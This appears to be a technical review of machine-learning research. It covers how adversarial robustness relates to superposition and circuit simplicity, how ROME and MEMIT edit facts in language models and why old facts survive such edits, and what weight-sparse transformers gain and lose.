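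Adversarial training tended to leave networks with fewer features as tasks got harder and more features as networks got larger. The fitted trend implies that, under the strongest adversarial training, each step up a four-step scale of difficulty lowered the feature count by a further 22% of its original level. Among networks with one hidden layer, those with 8 units lost features on every task, while those with 512 units gained features even with ten categories. Bereska and colleagues suggest that a network with spare capacity adds features that help it resist attacks, whereas one short of capacity has to lose some.

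In ResNet-18, the same kind of classifier that Gorton and Lewis studied, adversarial training halved the number of features in some early layers and raised it up to fourfold in deeper ones. When the network was a quarter of its normal width, the number no longer rose in the deeper layers. These networks sorted small pictures into ten categories, a much easier task than ImageNet's 1,000, so these results and Gorton and Lewis's could both be correct. Using both measures on the same networks would show whether the results differ because of the task or the measure.

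The rise in the number of features is strong evidence against the simplest version of the hypothesis, that robustness requires fewer features. It is weaker evidence against a role for overlap, because the count doesn't measure how the features are arranged. A network could gain features and still become more robust if it arranged them so that an attacker could exploit the overlaps less. Bereska and colleagues also found results that their account doesn't explain, including cases where mild adversarial training raised the count and stronger training lowered it below the starting point.

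### Do robust networks drop fragile features?

Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, proposes that adversarial training reduces superposition by making a network drop features an attacker can easily corrupt, which leaves fewer features to share the same dimensions. The idea builds on Ilyas and colleagues' 2019 argument that image classifiers rely on patterns that predict the right answer on clean images but don't survive small changes.

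To test this, Elimadi used the same 100 features and 20 hidden units as Gorton and Lewis, but made 30 features strong (multiplied by 6) and 70 weak (multiplied by 0.2). The adversarially trained networks dropped exactly the 70 weak features at all four levels of sparsity tested, while the ordinary networks dropped none at the two highest levels.

The settings made this match almost inevitable. The attack could change an input by up to 10% of the average input's length, which depends almost entirely on the strong features. When features are absent 80% of the time, that limit is about 1.3. A weak feature never exceeds 0.2, so the attack could change it by several times its maximum value. Dropping a weak feature also adds very little to the network's error, because the error is squared and a weak feature contributes 1/900 as much as a strong one.

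Elimadi also limited the test to levels of sparsity at which the adversarially trained networks consistently dropped more features than the ordinary ones. Elimadi reports that the dropped features also overlapped more harmfully with others, but this finding needs checking because the formula given for it compares the 20 hidden units, while the claim is about the 100 features.

The experiment therefore shows that adversarial training can remove features that an attack would swamp, but not that the features a real classifier loses are the fragile ones. The proposal fits the networks where Bereska and colleagues saw the feature count fall, but not those where it rose, unless training replaced fragile features with a larger number of sturdier ones.

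### Simpler features without simpler circuits

The claim that robust models are more interpretable goes back to *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations* (Engstrom and colleagues, 2019), which studied image classifiers. Gorton and Lewis cite it for the finding that adversarially trained models have neurons corresponding to concepts that people recognise. They think less superposition would explain this, since a neuron could then represent a single feature. If they are right, interpretability and robustness to attack go together, but both reduce the number of features a network can represent. Bereska and colleagues are more doubtful, because having fewer features can hardly explain why a network that gains features is interpretable.

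A model with recognisable features may still lack a traceable mechanism, however. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (Elimadi, September 2026) measured both in GPT-2 small. Elimadi trained two versions of the model further on the same billion tokens in the same order. One received ordinary training. For the other, half the training objective came from attacks that shifted the vector representing each token by up to 10% of the average vector's length. Similar attacks afterwards raised the ordinary version's prediction loss by 1.64 and the robust version's by 0.36. Both versions still chose the right name in the task with Mary and John more than 99% of the time, so a difference between their circuits can't simply mean one had lost the skill.

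The robust version's features were somewhat simpler. A sparse autoencoder reconstructed its activations with 2.65% less error, and 1,196 features were active at the relevant positions in the prompt, compared with 1,612 in the ordinary version.

To compare circuits, Elimadi ranked the 32,491 connections between the model's attention heads and MLP layers by their estimated importance. A circuit consisted of the top $k$ connections. All the others carried their values from a prompt with the two names swapped. The circuit's faithfulness was

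$$F(k)=\frac{Y_k-Y_{\text{swapped}}}{Y_{\text{normal}}-Y_{\text{swapped}}}$$

where $Y$ is the logit of the right name minus that of the wrong one. For example, if the difference is 3 on the normal prompt and −3 on the swapped one, a circuit that produces 2.4 has a faithfulness of 90%. The threshold is the faithfulness that a set of connections must reach to count as an explanation of the behaviour, and the comparison depends on where one sets it:

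| Faithfulness required | Connections, ordinary version | Connections, robust version |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 512 | 1,000 |
| 80% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 85% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 90% | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| 95% | 16,000 | 2,000 |

Elimadi tested only certain circuit sizes, so a tie means both versions crossed the threshold somewhere between the same two sizes. The advantage at 90% and 95% also appeared in the three other robust versions that passed the preliminary checks, and in a pair of models trained on a different text dataset.

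A researcher who wanted a rough account of the behaviour would therefore find the ordinary version at least as easy to explain, even though it has more features. A nearly complete account would need about half of all the connections in the ordinary version, but only 6% of those in the robust one. Elimadi treats anything below 85% as too incomplete to call a circuit. That cutoff is reasonable, but it excludes the only threshold at which the ordinary version did better.

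The last few percent of the ordinary version's behaviour seems to be spread thinly over thousands of connections. If this is redundancy, adversarial training made the network both less redundant and easier to trace. But it could also be interference between overlapping features. Elimadi looked for backups using the method of Gong and colleagues, but only in circuits of 10 to 14 components, which were far from faithful, so the test can't show which version had more backups.

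Faithfulness measures only whether a circuit is sufficient to reproduce the model's behavior, so a smaller circuit doesn't guarantee a model that is easier to edit. A thousand connections is also far more than a person can follow, and nobody tried to explain what those connections did.

The experiment offers qualified support for the older claim that robust models are more interpretable. It extends the claim from recognisable features to circuits, but only for nearly complete explanations of one simple task in a small model. On a second task, comparing years, the robust version needed fewer connections at 95%, but it also performed worse, so its circuit may be smaller only because it was less capable at the task. The attacks shifted token vectors in ways that no typed prompt could exactly reproduce, and the experiment didn't measure resistance to adversarial text.

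### Do pruned networks resist attack?

Evidence from pruned networks is mixed, and much of it comes from older image classifiers. *Sparse DNNs with Improved Adversarial Robustness* (Guo et al., 2018) found that moderate sparsity made networks more robust to adversarial inputs, but too much made them less robust. *Adversarial Robustness vs. Model Compression, or Both?* (Ye et al., 2019) found that combining pruning with adversarial training could keep networks robust, while training an equally small network from the start didn't work as well. Extra weights may therefore be more useful for finding a robust solution during training than for running the trained network.

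Superposition suggests one reason for the mixed results. Removing connections doesn't necessarily reduce the number of dimensions in which a network stores its features, and it may remove some of the paths along which interference travels. Squeezing activity into fewer dimensions, however, forces features to overlap. Stevinson and colleagues found that this can happen without narrowing a layer. When they increased weight decay, which keeps weights small during training, the number of dimensions that the activity effectively occupied fell from 29 to 6, and the correlation between attacks and the overlaps rose from 0.14 to 0.79. Attacks therefore made more use of the overlaps, but this doesn't measure whether they became more likely to succeed.

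As with noisy inputs, the number of weights that remain is therefore a poor guide to how well a pruned network will resist attack.

### Why needing more parameters isn't needing copies

In *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, Bubeck and Sellke (2021) proved that a network that fits noisy data very closely can be smooth only if it has many more parameters than it needs to fit the data. They measure smoothness by the Lipschitz constant, the largest change in output per unit of change in input. When this constant is low, a small change to any input can change the output only slightly, so the theorem might seem to show that robustness to attack requires redundancy.

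Let $n$ be the number of training examples, $d$ the number of dimensions in each input and $p$ the number of parameters. Let $\sigma^2$ be the noise level, meaning the part of the labels' variation that the inputs can't predict, and suppose that the network's average squared error on the training data is below $\sigma^2$ by at least $\epsilon$. Then, with high probability and leaving out constants and logarithmic factors,

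$$\operatorname{Lip}(f)\;\gtrsim\;\frac{\epsilon}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}$$

With about as many parameters as examples, the Lipschitz constant is at least of order $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the input dimension, or 28 for images of 784 pixels. Keeping it at a fixed low value takes about $nd$ parameters for $n$ examples. The result covers any model whose output varies smoothly with its parameters, provided they aren't enormous. It also requires inputs from a distribution in which smooth functions stay close to their average, such as points spread evenly over a high-dimensional sphere.

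The proof works by counting functions. Fitting the data better than the noise level means matching some of the noise by luck. For one fixed function with Lipschitz constant $L$, the chance of matching $n$ random labels is at most about $e^{-nd/L^2}$, because a smooth function in many dimensions can't easily take very different values at typical points. A model with $p$ parameters can express roughly $e^{p}$ distinct functions. One of them is likely to fit only if

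$$p\;\gtrsim\;\frac{nd}{L^2}$$

The parameters are needed to give the model enough smooth functions to choose from, and exact copies don't add any. If a network averages the outputs of two identical halves, it has twice as many parameters as one half but computes the same function, with the same Lipschitz constant. If the design forces the halves to share their weights, Bubeck and Sellke count each shared weight once, so the duplicate doesn't raise the parameter count $p$.

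Their paper also contains an example of a smooth model with no backups. It places a small bump around each training example $x_i$ and scales the bump to match the label $y_i$:

$$f(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{n} g(\lVert x-x_i\rVert)\,y_i$$

The function $g$ falls smoothly from 1 at the centre of a bump to 0 at a distance of 1. In high dimensions, the examples are typically at least that far apart, so only one bump is active at each example. The model needs $n(d+1)$ parameters, close to the theorem's minimum. Removing a bump loses the answer to its example completely, because no other bump is active there. A model can therefore have as many parameters as the theorem requires and change smoothly everywhere, yet have none of the redundancy that matters for hardware faults or edits. This model would also be easy to edit, since changing one $y_i$ changes the answer only near one example.

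In a version of the theorem for sparse networks, the number of nonzero weights replaces $p$, apart from a logarithmic factor. Pruning three quarters of the weights would then double the lower limit on the Lipschitz constant. The network might not become less smooth, because its constant may already have been well above the limit. According to *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (Peter, 2026), Kumar, Luo and Sellke extended the law in 2024 with a new parameter count. It also includes how much the choice of which weights to keep reveals about the data, because making that choice is another way of fitting the data.

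In practice, the law gives only a rough guide to network size. Bubeck and Sellke applied it to MNIST, a set of 60,000 images of handwritten digits. They guessed that the images vary in only 15 to 150 dimensions, which implies one to ten million parameters. Networks in earlier experiments had become robust at between 200,000 and 3 million parameters, though Bubeck and Sellke call the comparison highly speculative. For ImageNet, they estimated 10 to 100 billion parameters, while the networks then being trained for robustness on it had 100 million to 1 billion.

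The law also doesn't apply to a model that stops training before it fits the noise. Having enough parameters doesn't guarantee robustness either. Peter cites a 2023 study by Bombari and colleagues in which one type of model remained fragile no matter how large it was. That type trains only its last layer, on top of fixed random features.

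## How far does redundancy defeat attempts to edit a model's knowledge?

Redundancy rarely stops an editor from changing a model's answer to a direct question, but it does seem to stop many edits from removing the old fact, which the model can often still produce by another route. Many edits also fail for reasons unrelated to redundancy, such as changing more than the editor intended.

Most of the evidence concerns locate-and-edit methods, which look for the layers where a model recalls a fact and then change the weights there. The two best known, ROME and MEMIT, date from 2022, and many newer methods refine them.

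### Finding and rewriting a fact

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced ROME in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. To find facts, they used causal tracing, which runs the model three times. Suppose the prompt is "The Space Needle is in downtown", which the model should complete with "Seattle":

1. The clean run processes the prompt normally, and the researchers save every internal vector.
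2. The corrupted run adds random noise to the vectors for "The Space Needle", so the model will probably get the city wrong.
3. The restoration run repeats the corrupted run but puts back one saved vector, at one token and one layer.

If "Seattle" becomes more probable in the third run, the restored vector carried information that the model uses to recall the fact. Across 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, the noise reduced the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single vector in layer 15, at the last token of the subject ("Needle"), recovered 8.7 of those points. At that token, MLP outputs mattered much more than attention outputs.

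Meng and colleagues concluded that MLP layers in the middle of the model recall facts about a subject when they process its last token, and that later attention heads copy the result to the end of the prompt. They also conjectured that any of these middle layers could store any fact equally well, so the theory behind their editing method, ROME, does not require a fact to be stored in one particular layer.

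ROME changes one matrix in one of these layers. Let $k$ be the activations of the layer's neurons and $W$ the matrix that turns them into the layer's output, $Wk$. To move the Space Needle to Paris, ROME needs two vectors. The key $k_*$ is the average value of $k$ at "Needle" when the name follows various short pieces of text. The value $v_*$ is an output that would make the model answer "Paris". ROME finds it by gradient descent, with a penalty for changing how the model continues "Space Needle is a". The new matrix is

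$$\hat W = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{T},\qquad \Lambda=\frac{v_*-Wk_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{T}k_*}$$

The numerator of $\Lambda$ is the gap between the output the editor wants and the output the layer gives now. The matrix $C$, estimated from Wikipedia text, records how keys vary in general, and multiplying by $C^{-1}$ plays down the directions that many subjects share. The effect on any input $k$ is

$$(\hat W-W)\,k = s(k)\,(v_*-Wk_*),\qquad s(k)=\frac{(C^{-1}k_*)^{T}k}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{T}k_*}$$

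where $s(k)$ measures how closely $k$ matches the Space Needle's key. For an exact match, $s$ is 1 and the output becomes $v_*$. If the Eiffel Tower's key has an $s$ of 0.05, its output shifts by 5% of the gap.

This formula has two consequences that help explain later failures. First, the edit is added to the old weights, which stay in place. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) describes the result as the original matrix plus a rank-one matrix, which can change the output only along a single direction. Second, no other layer changes.

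The other is that the key represents the subject rather than a particular fact about it. A token can draw only on the tokens before it, so if a prompt starts with "The Space Needle", the edited layer gives the same output at "Needle" whether the rest of the prompt is about the building's city, height or colour. The vector $v_*$ has to produce "Paris" for the question about the city without changing the answers to the others, and the penalty on "Space Needle is a" is the only part of the method that directly protects those answers.

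### Spreading an edit over several layers

ROME inserts one fact at a time. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022) designed MEMIT, described in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, to insert thousands at once. In GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, causal tracing pointed to the MLP layers from 3 to 8, and MEMIT edits all six. It first calculates what the residual stream should contain after layer 8 for each subject. Layer 3 then supplies a sixth of the required change, layer 4 a fifth of what is still missing, and so on until layer 8 supplies the remainder. Within each layer, the change to the matrix is

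$$\Delta = RK^{T}\,(C_0+KK^{T})^{-1}$$

The columns of $K$ are the keys of the new facts, and the columns of $R$ are the changes in output that those keys should cause. $C_0$ represents the keys of existing facts, and giving it more weight preserves those facts better but stores the new ones less accurately. For a single fact, this is ROME's formula with an extra 1 in the denominator, so the update at each layer makes only part of the intended change in output, to limit the effect on existing facts, whereas ROME's update makes all of it.

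MEMIT's six changes aren't backups for one another. They add up to one edit, so losing one of them would weaken it.

After 10,000 edits to GPT-J, the model gave the new answer 96.7% of the time, and 89.7% of the time when the question was reworded. Its accuracy on unrelated facts was 26.6%, compared with 27.0% before the edits. After ROME made the same edits one after another, the model gave the new answer only 21.0% of the time, and its accuracy on unrelated facts fell to 0.9%.

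### Why doesn't finding a fact show where to edit it?

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* found a very weak link between tracing results and editing success, which would be puzzling if each fact were stored in a single location.

Edits can also work at very different depths. In *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions*, He, Chen and colleagues (2026) applied ROME to different layers of GPT-J. In a test on 100 facts, editing layer 5 or 10 made the new answer more probable than the old one in every case. The success rate was 97% at layer 15 and 94% at layer 20. For reworded questions it fell further, from 99.5% at layer 5 to 73% at layer 20.

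Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg propose an explanation in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (June 2026). They studied the 8-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1 and Qwen3 on 2,000 prompts each, such as "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is".

The first experiment froze the vectors for "Angela Merkel" after a given layer, so that later layers couldn't process the name further. On average, the models could still answer "German" if the freeze came after about layer 5 in Llama or layer 8 in Qwen.

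Next, they looked for the layers that were necessary before that point. They let only a chosen set of layers process "Angela Merkel" and gave all the layers in between vectors from a prompt about Bill Gates, whose mother tongue is English. If the model still answered "German", those in-between layers were unnecessary. They skipped as many layers as possible at each step, which left a path where every remaining layer was needed. These paths averaged 5.9 steps in Llama and 8.0 in Qwen, counting the initial word vectors as a step. The paths skipped at least one layer for 79% of facts in Qwen but only 33% in Llama, so "non-contiguous" describes Qwen's paths much better than Llama's.

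Finally, they repeated the search but let the path end at any layer. This produced a different path for 80.1% of the facts in Llama and 82.7% in Qwen. The alternative paths were longer and ended much deeper, at around layer 14 in Llama and layer 18 in Qwen. For about a third of prompts, joining the start of one path to the end of the other still produced the right answer.

This is good evidence that models can recall a fact in more than one way, but it doesn't show how independent the paths are. Two paths count as different even if they share some layers, and damage to a shared layer could break both. Hochman and colleagues also say it is unclear whether models normally use the deeper paths or whether these are remnants of training. Even an unused path could matter for editing if it becomes active once an edit disrupts the usual one.

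Hochman and colleagues suggest that an edit succeeds when it changes any step needed to recall the fact, even if the model stores the fact at a different step. This would explain why tracing is a poor guide to where to edit. However, their experiments replaced activations rather than editing weights, so they didn't test the suggestion directly. The suggestion also doesn't easily explain why late edits work. If GPT-J finishes recalling most facts as early as Llama and Qwen do, layer 20 shouldn't be a necessary step, yet edits there usually worked. A simpler explanation for these edits, and for successful edits at randomly chosen heads, is that the new signal may just outweigh the old answer.

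### Where does the old fact go?

If an edit only outweighs the old answer, weakening the edit should bring that answer back. Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026) tested this in *One Mask to Rule Them All*. They used ROME and MEMIT to edit facts in three models, then looked for a small set of weights in the edited matrix that would reverse the edits if zeroed. For each model, they trained one such set, or mask, on thousands of ROME edits and another on 1,000 MEMIT edits. Training rewarded a mask for making the old answers more probable than the new ones, zeroing few weights, and keeping the model's output close to the original.

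They then applied the masks to edits that hadn't been used in training:

| Method and model | Weights set to zero in the masked matrix | Old answer more probable than new | Same top answer as before the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME, GPT-2 XL | 10.0% | 82% | 77% |
| ROME, Llama-3.2-3B | 10.0% | 79% | 72% |
| ROME, Qwen2.5-7B | 15.3% | 68% | 66% |
| MEMIT, GPT-2 XL | 4.5% | 74% | 78% |
| MEMIT, Llama-3.2-3B | 8.8% | 78% | 65% |
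| MEMIT, Qwen2.5-7B | 7.9% | 70% | 60% |

Without a mask, the old answer was more probable than the new one in at most 7.2% of cases. The same mask also worked on facts about subjects it had never been trained on, so the old answers must have survived somewhere in the edited model rather than come from the mask.

The result doesn't show where the old facts survived. They could have come from other layers, as the redundancy explanation predicts, or from the original weights that remain in the edited matrix. Holmov and colleagues also ran a cruder but more informative test, removing the largest weights in the edited matrix without using a trained mask. They had to remove about 40% of the weights in GPT-2 XL and 50% in Llama to reverse most of the edits. With so much of the matrix missing, other layers probably supplied at least part of the old facts.

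To see how the edits had suppressed the old answers, Holmov and colleagues measured how much each layer raised the logit of the relevant answer. In GPT-2 XL, the layer that ROME edited contributed 35 times as much to the new answer as it had to the original one. Later attention heads also contributed far more than usual, while later MLP layers contributed about as much as before the edit. The mask removed the increase from the attention heads and left the later MLP layers mostly unchanged. Llama showed a similar pattern, although the edited layer's contribution rose only modestly and the increase from the attention heads came several layers later.

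Holmov and colleagues conclude that edits succeed through "overattention", in which later heads attend so heavily to the edited signal that it overrides the old fact. When they kept the mask on during editing, ROME's success rate dropped from 98% to 38%. The masked weights are important but not strictly necessary, since more than a third of edits still succeeded. Blocking an equal number of randomly chosen weights would show how much of the drop is specific to the mask.

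An earlier study suggests that edits can succeed with much less extra attention. In *Revealing and Mitigating Over-Attention in Knowledge Editing*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2025) added a penalty during editing to keep the most-changed attention heads closer to their original behaviour. In tests on five models and five editing methods, this reduced the success of edits by only 0.19%. The new fact may therefore override the old one because its signal is strong, with extreme over-attention as a common side effect.

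Either way, these results fit the earlier prediction that redundancy hinders deletion more than replacement. Anyone with access to the edited weights could train a mask to recover facts that an editor meant to delete. Holmov and colleagues needed about 40 GPU-hours to train one for ROME and 15 for MEMIT.

### Writing the same fact six times

A single edit fails most clearly on questions that require a model to combine two facts. Suppose an editor changes the model's stored location for the Burj Khalifa to Spain and then asks which country the world's tallest building is in. The model must first identify the building as the Burj Khalifa and then recall its country. If the edit is in layer 5, the model may not identify the building until a later layer, when it can no longer use the edited fact.

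He and colleagues tried to solve this by adding redundancy. Their method, Redundant Editing, uses ROME to write the same fact separately into several layers of the original model, then combines the edited layers. Each layer receives the complete edit, rather than part of it as in MEMIT.

| | Layer 5 only | Layers 5, 8, 11, 15, 17 and 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Two-step questions, edited fact needed first | 28.3% | 23.3% |
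| Two-step questions, edited fact needed second | 3.9% | 39.8% |
| Average of the two | 16.1% | 31.6% |
| Locality, on a separate set of facts | 76.3% | 17.0% |

The whole gain came from questions that needed the edited fact in the second step. Accuracy fell on the others, partly because the edited answer became so dominant that the model often gave it as the final answer. Editing also severely reduced locality and made the model's text much more repetitive. Few people would accept these harms when the model still got two thirds of two-step questions wrong.

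The gain may have come from changing more of the layers that could supply the fact, which would suggest that redundancy was the obstacle, but six copies also produce a much stronger signal than one. Two copies, in layers 5 and 20, scored only 6.4% when the edited fact came second, while a single copy in layer 20 scored 10.0%, so a late copy was not enough on its own. He and colleagues attribute this to late edits working poorly when a question is reworded, so that having several copies makes it more likely that the model can use one. Comparing six copies with an equally strong edit in one layer would help separate the effect of editing more layers from that of a stronger signal.

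It would also help to know the model's wrong answers. If a model edited only in layer 5 still placed the tallest building in the United Arab Emirates, a later layer was probably supplying the old fact. If it named some other wrong country, the edit had more likely disrupted the reasoning instead.

### When the new answer turns up in the wrong place

If a model stores knowledge redundantly, we would expect it to keep giving the old answer after an edit. Many edits fail in the opposite way, and the model gives the new answer to questions the edit shouldn't affect.

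Wang and colleagues found that after an edit changed the Eiffel Tower's location to New York, a model might also give New York as the tower's colour. They tested GPT-J on other attributes of subjects that they had edited with ROME. The correct answer was more probable than the edited one 79.7% of the time before the edit but only 11.9% afterwards. MEMIT was little better, at 17.4%. A standard locality test missed the problem because it covered different subjects, such as the Louvre. On that test, ROME's score fell only from 82.4% to 79.5%.

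This is expected from ROME's formula, since the key identifies the subject but not the question. Extra pathways for the old facts can't explain the wrong answer, because they would make it less likely. Wang and colleagues also found a more direct cause in the attention weights, which the edit changes. When they restored the original weights in ten consecutive layers and left the edited matrix alone, the probability of the wrong answer fell by 54% on one test and 90% on another.

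Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) found a similar problem with negation in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, which tested nine locate-and-edit methods on Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 by changing facts such as a French actress's native language. After 2,000 MEMIT edits, Llama 3 gave the new answer to 98.2% of direct prompts, such as "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is", but also to 69.4% of prompts that ended in "is not". When they trained the edit on the negated prompt, the model still gave the new answer to 81.5% of the prompts without "not".

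Liu and colleagues compare such edits to adversarial attacks, which also search for the easiest way to produce a chosen output. They say the edit creates a shortcut from the name to the new answer, so the words between them have little effect. The order of processing could explain this, since the model computes the vector for "Darrieux" before it reaches "is not". The edited layer therefore can't respond to the negation, and only later parts of the model can.

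The failure isn't universal, however. On a different set of facts, MEMIT succeeded on fewer direct prompts (77.5%), but only 6.2% of negated prompts produced the new answer. Some of the errors may also predate the edits, because a model that already handles negation badly will continue to do so. The main results don't include the unedited models for comparison.

Their second test gives the redundancy explanation more support. After MEMIT edits to Qwen2.5, the model gave the new answer 93.4% of the time but labelled a statement of the new fact true only 37.3% of the time, below the 50% or so expected from guessing. The old fact may have led the model to reject the new one, although a general tendency to answer "false" would produce the same result.

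### Entangled facts and generous tests

Edits can also interfere with one another because thousands of facts share the same matrix. In ROME's formula, $s(k)$ is seldom exactly zero for other subjects, so every edit leaks a little. If each leak is 1% of an edit and the directions are random, 10,000 of them typically add up to

$$\sqrt{10{,}000}\times 1\% = 100\%$$

or as much as one complete edit. Leaks in the same direction would add up faster. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) measured this kind of damage in GPT-J by making MEMIT edits one at a time. The model's accuracy on neighbouring facts declined continuously as the edits accumulated, and it also forgot some of the earlier edits, though far fewer than with ROME. Like the interference that makes networks vulnerable to adversarial inputs, this comes from sharing space, not from having spare copies.

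Other failures occur because the methods are narrow. He et al. cite earlier findings that ROME edits often don't carry over to the reverse of a statement or to synonyms. An edit that places the Space Needle in Paris might therefore have no effect on a question about the landmarks of Paris. The edited layer responds to a key based on "Space Needle", and a prompt that doesn't contain the name may never produce that key.

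Weak tests make these problems harder to see. *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn* (Gu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) examined teacher forcing, a common practice in which the test supplies the correct earlier tokens of an answer before the model predicts the next one. For the answer "New York City", the test would supply "New York" even if the model had begun with "Paris". AlphaEdit, a recent editing method, scored 96.2% with teacher forcing and 78.0% without it. The unedited model's score also fell, from 45.7% to 18.1%.

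Gu and colleagues then gave the edited models multiple-choice questions that listed both the old answer and the new one. The models chose the new answer much less often than their scores on standard tests would suggest. This is another sign that old facts survive editing, because listing both answers tests whether the model still favors the old one. But the edits were made with a different kind of prompt, so some of these failures may occur because the editing method doesn't generalize across prompts.

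### Which failures are due to redundancy?

Redundancy is at most a minor obstacle to changing how a model answers direct questions. The layer 5 edits that He and colleagues made almost always succeeded, even when the question was reworded, so backups were rarely strong enough to resist them. This is a weak test, since the model only has to rate one answer above another, but it is the one most editors have used.

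When the old answer returns under a new wording, the result is harder to interpret, because the edit may not have activated for the subject in the reworded prompt. He and colleagues found evidence for this by comparing the keys that the original and reworded prompts produced for the same subject. The cosine similarity between them fell from about 0.80 at layer 5 to 0.50 at layer 25, and the edits' success on reworded questions fell with it. A less similar key generally means a smaller $s(k)$, and so a weaker edit. This explains why deeper edits generalise worse, without assuming that deeper layers have more backups.

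The best evidence for redundancy is therefore that the old answer to the same prompt returns after part of the edited matrix is removed. Even then, the rest of the matrix may be producing some of the answer. A stricter test would remove the edited layer's contribution entirely and check whether the old answer returned. It could also compare the facts for which Hochman and colleagues found an alternative path with the roughly 20% for which they didn't. If redundancy preserves old facts, they should return much more often in the first group. If they return equally often in both, either the search for alternative paths missed the ones that matter or something other than redundancy preserves the old facts.

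## Can a network be trained to have simple circuits, and what does it lose?

Small networks learn much simpler circuits if training holds most of their weights at zero, but they need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary networks to reach the same performance. If the proposed trade-off is real, these networks should be easier to edit and to break. There is some indirect evidence on both points, but a brief search found no test of weight-sparse transformers under hardware faults or noisy inputs.

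### Training with most weights at zero

In an ordinary transformer, every neuron can read from and write to every channel of the residual stream (a channel is one number in the vector). Training can therefore spread a concept across many channels and use each neuron for several purposes. Gao and colleagues remove most of these connections. Their sparsest models keep about one weight in 1,000, so a 2,048 by 2,048 matrix has about 4,200 nonzero weights instead of 4.2 million.

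After each training step, the training program sets all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. It begins with a dense network and usually lowers the number of weights it keeps over the first half of training. A weight set to zero can become nonzero again, because the next step updates every weight and the program keeps any that grow large enough. The program also keeps only the largest quarter of the activations at each point where components read or write.

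Other methods make activations sparse but leave the weights dense. In an online comment, *The difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Leo Gao explains that sparse weights are a simple way to rule out interference weights, connections that exist only because features overlap. He calls the training expense a "terrible cost".

### Pruning out a circuit

Gao and colleagues wrote 20 small tasks in which the model chooses between two ways of continuing some Python code. In one task, the right choice depends on whether a variable holds a string or a set. To find the circuit for a task, they attached an on-off switch to every node. Each node is a single neuron, a single channel inside an attention head, or a place where a component reads or writes one channel of the residual stream. Switching a node off mean-ablates it.

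An optimiser then adjusts the switches to minimise

$$\text{task loss} + c \times \text{number of nodes left on}$$

where $c$ sets the penalty for each extra node. The usual target is a task loss of 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right answer a probability of about 86%. The size of the circuit is the number of connections among the nodes that remain.

This search keeps only sets of nodes that can do the task with everything else ablated, so the circuits it finds are sufficient in that sense. It doesn't guarantee that they are necessary, but performance on the tasks fell sharply when Gao and colleagues ablated them.

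### A circuit that counts brackets

Besides the circuit for quotation marks, Gao and colleagues traced one that decides whether a Python list should end with one closing bracket or two. It works in three steps:

1. Each opening bracket writes a signal to three channels of the residual stream.
2. A head in layer 2 reads this signal. It attends about equally to all the preceding tokens, so its output is the signal's average over the text.
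3. A head in layer 4 compares this average with a threshold and favours the double bracket if the average is higher.

Suppose an opening bracket counts as 1, any other token counts as 0, and the threshold is 0.07. A flat list with one opening bracket in 20 tokens averages 0.05, so the model writes one closing bracket. A nested list with two in 20 tokens averages 0.10, so it writes two. But if the nested list is 40 tokens long, the average drops to 0.05 and the model should wrongly write only one. Gao and colleagues confirmed this failure in the complete model. Predicting an unexpected failure is better evidence for an explanation than reproducing the behaviour it was built to explain. They also found that long lists caused errors in dense models of similar ability.

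The circuit is simple but not isolated, since its six channels have 283 connections to the rest of the network. The quotation-mark circuit is more isolated. Its four main parts have 41 connections, and the circuit uses nine of them. The other 32 may serve other behaviours, so editing one of these parts could still disrupt those behaviours.

Some duplication also remained. One head in layer 3 does almost the same calculation as the layer 2 head, another copies the layer 2 result, and both add to the same channel. Gao and colleagues left layer 3 out of their description and scaled up layer 2 to compensate. Layer 3 adds almost no new information, but the model performs worse without it. Zeroing its contribution to the channel raised the loss on ordinary code by 0.004, while replacing it with a linear function of layer 2's signal raised the loss by only 0.0007. The model apparently needs both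 layers to make the signal strong enough.

### Smaller circuits and larger bills

On average across the tasks, circuits in a sparse model had about a sixteenth as many connections as circuits in a dense model with a similar loss on general code. This is the main evidence that sparse training makes networks more interpretable.

Among sparse models of the same total size, setting more weights to zero makes circuits smaller but predictions worse. But when Gao and colleagues made a model wider without adding nonzero weights, both its predictions and its circuits improved. If a square matrix doubles in width and keeps the same number of nonzero weights, it has twice as many rows, so each row has half as many nonzero weights on average. The wider matrix also has more positions where training can place those weights.

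Most of the extra computation arises because current chips are poorly suited to scattered weights. An Nvidia H100 processor can do about 989 trillion operations a second when multiplying dense blocks of numbers, but only about 60 trillion on everything else, including scattered nonzero weights. Better software could recover some of the lost speed, but Gao and colleagues argue that even purpose-built chips would handle sparse networks less efficiently than dense ones, because the chips would need extra wiring to send each weight to the right place.

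They therefore don't expect such models ever to match the most capable ones. They also found it hard to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits interpretable. Even in small models, the circuits for harder tasks still had concepts spread over several nodes that also had other functions.

### Does pruning find the circuit that the model uses?

The sixteenfold figure is reliable only if the pruning method is. In *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, Drori (2026) trained similar models on simple English stories and again found smaller circuits in the sparse ones, clearly on two tasks and less consistently on a third. But the pruned circuits did not always reflect what the full model was doing.

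One test used a nonsense task, in which the right answer was "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. The search found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95% of the time, although the model had no reason to have learned the task. The real task, choosing "he" or "she", took about 10 nodes, which is somewhat reassuring. But if the search can assemble a circuit for a nonsense task, it may also assemble one for a real task that differs from how the model performs it.

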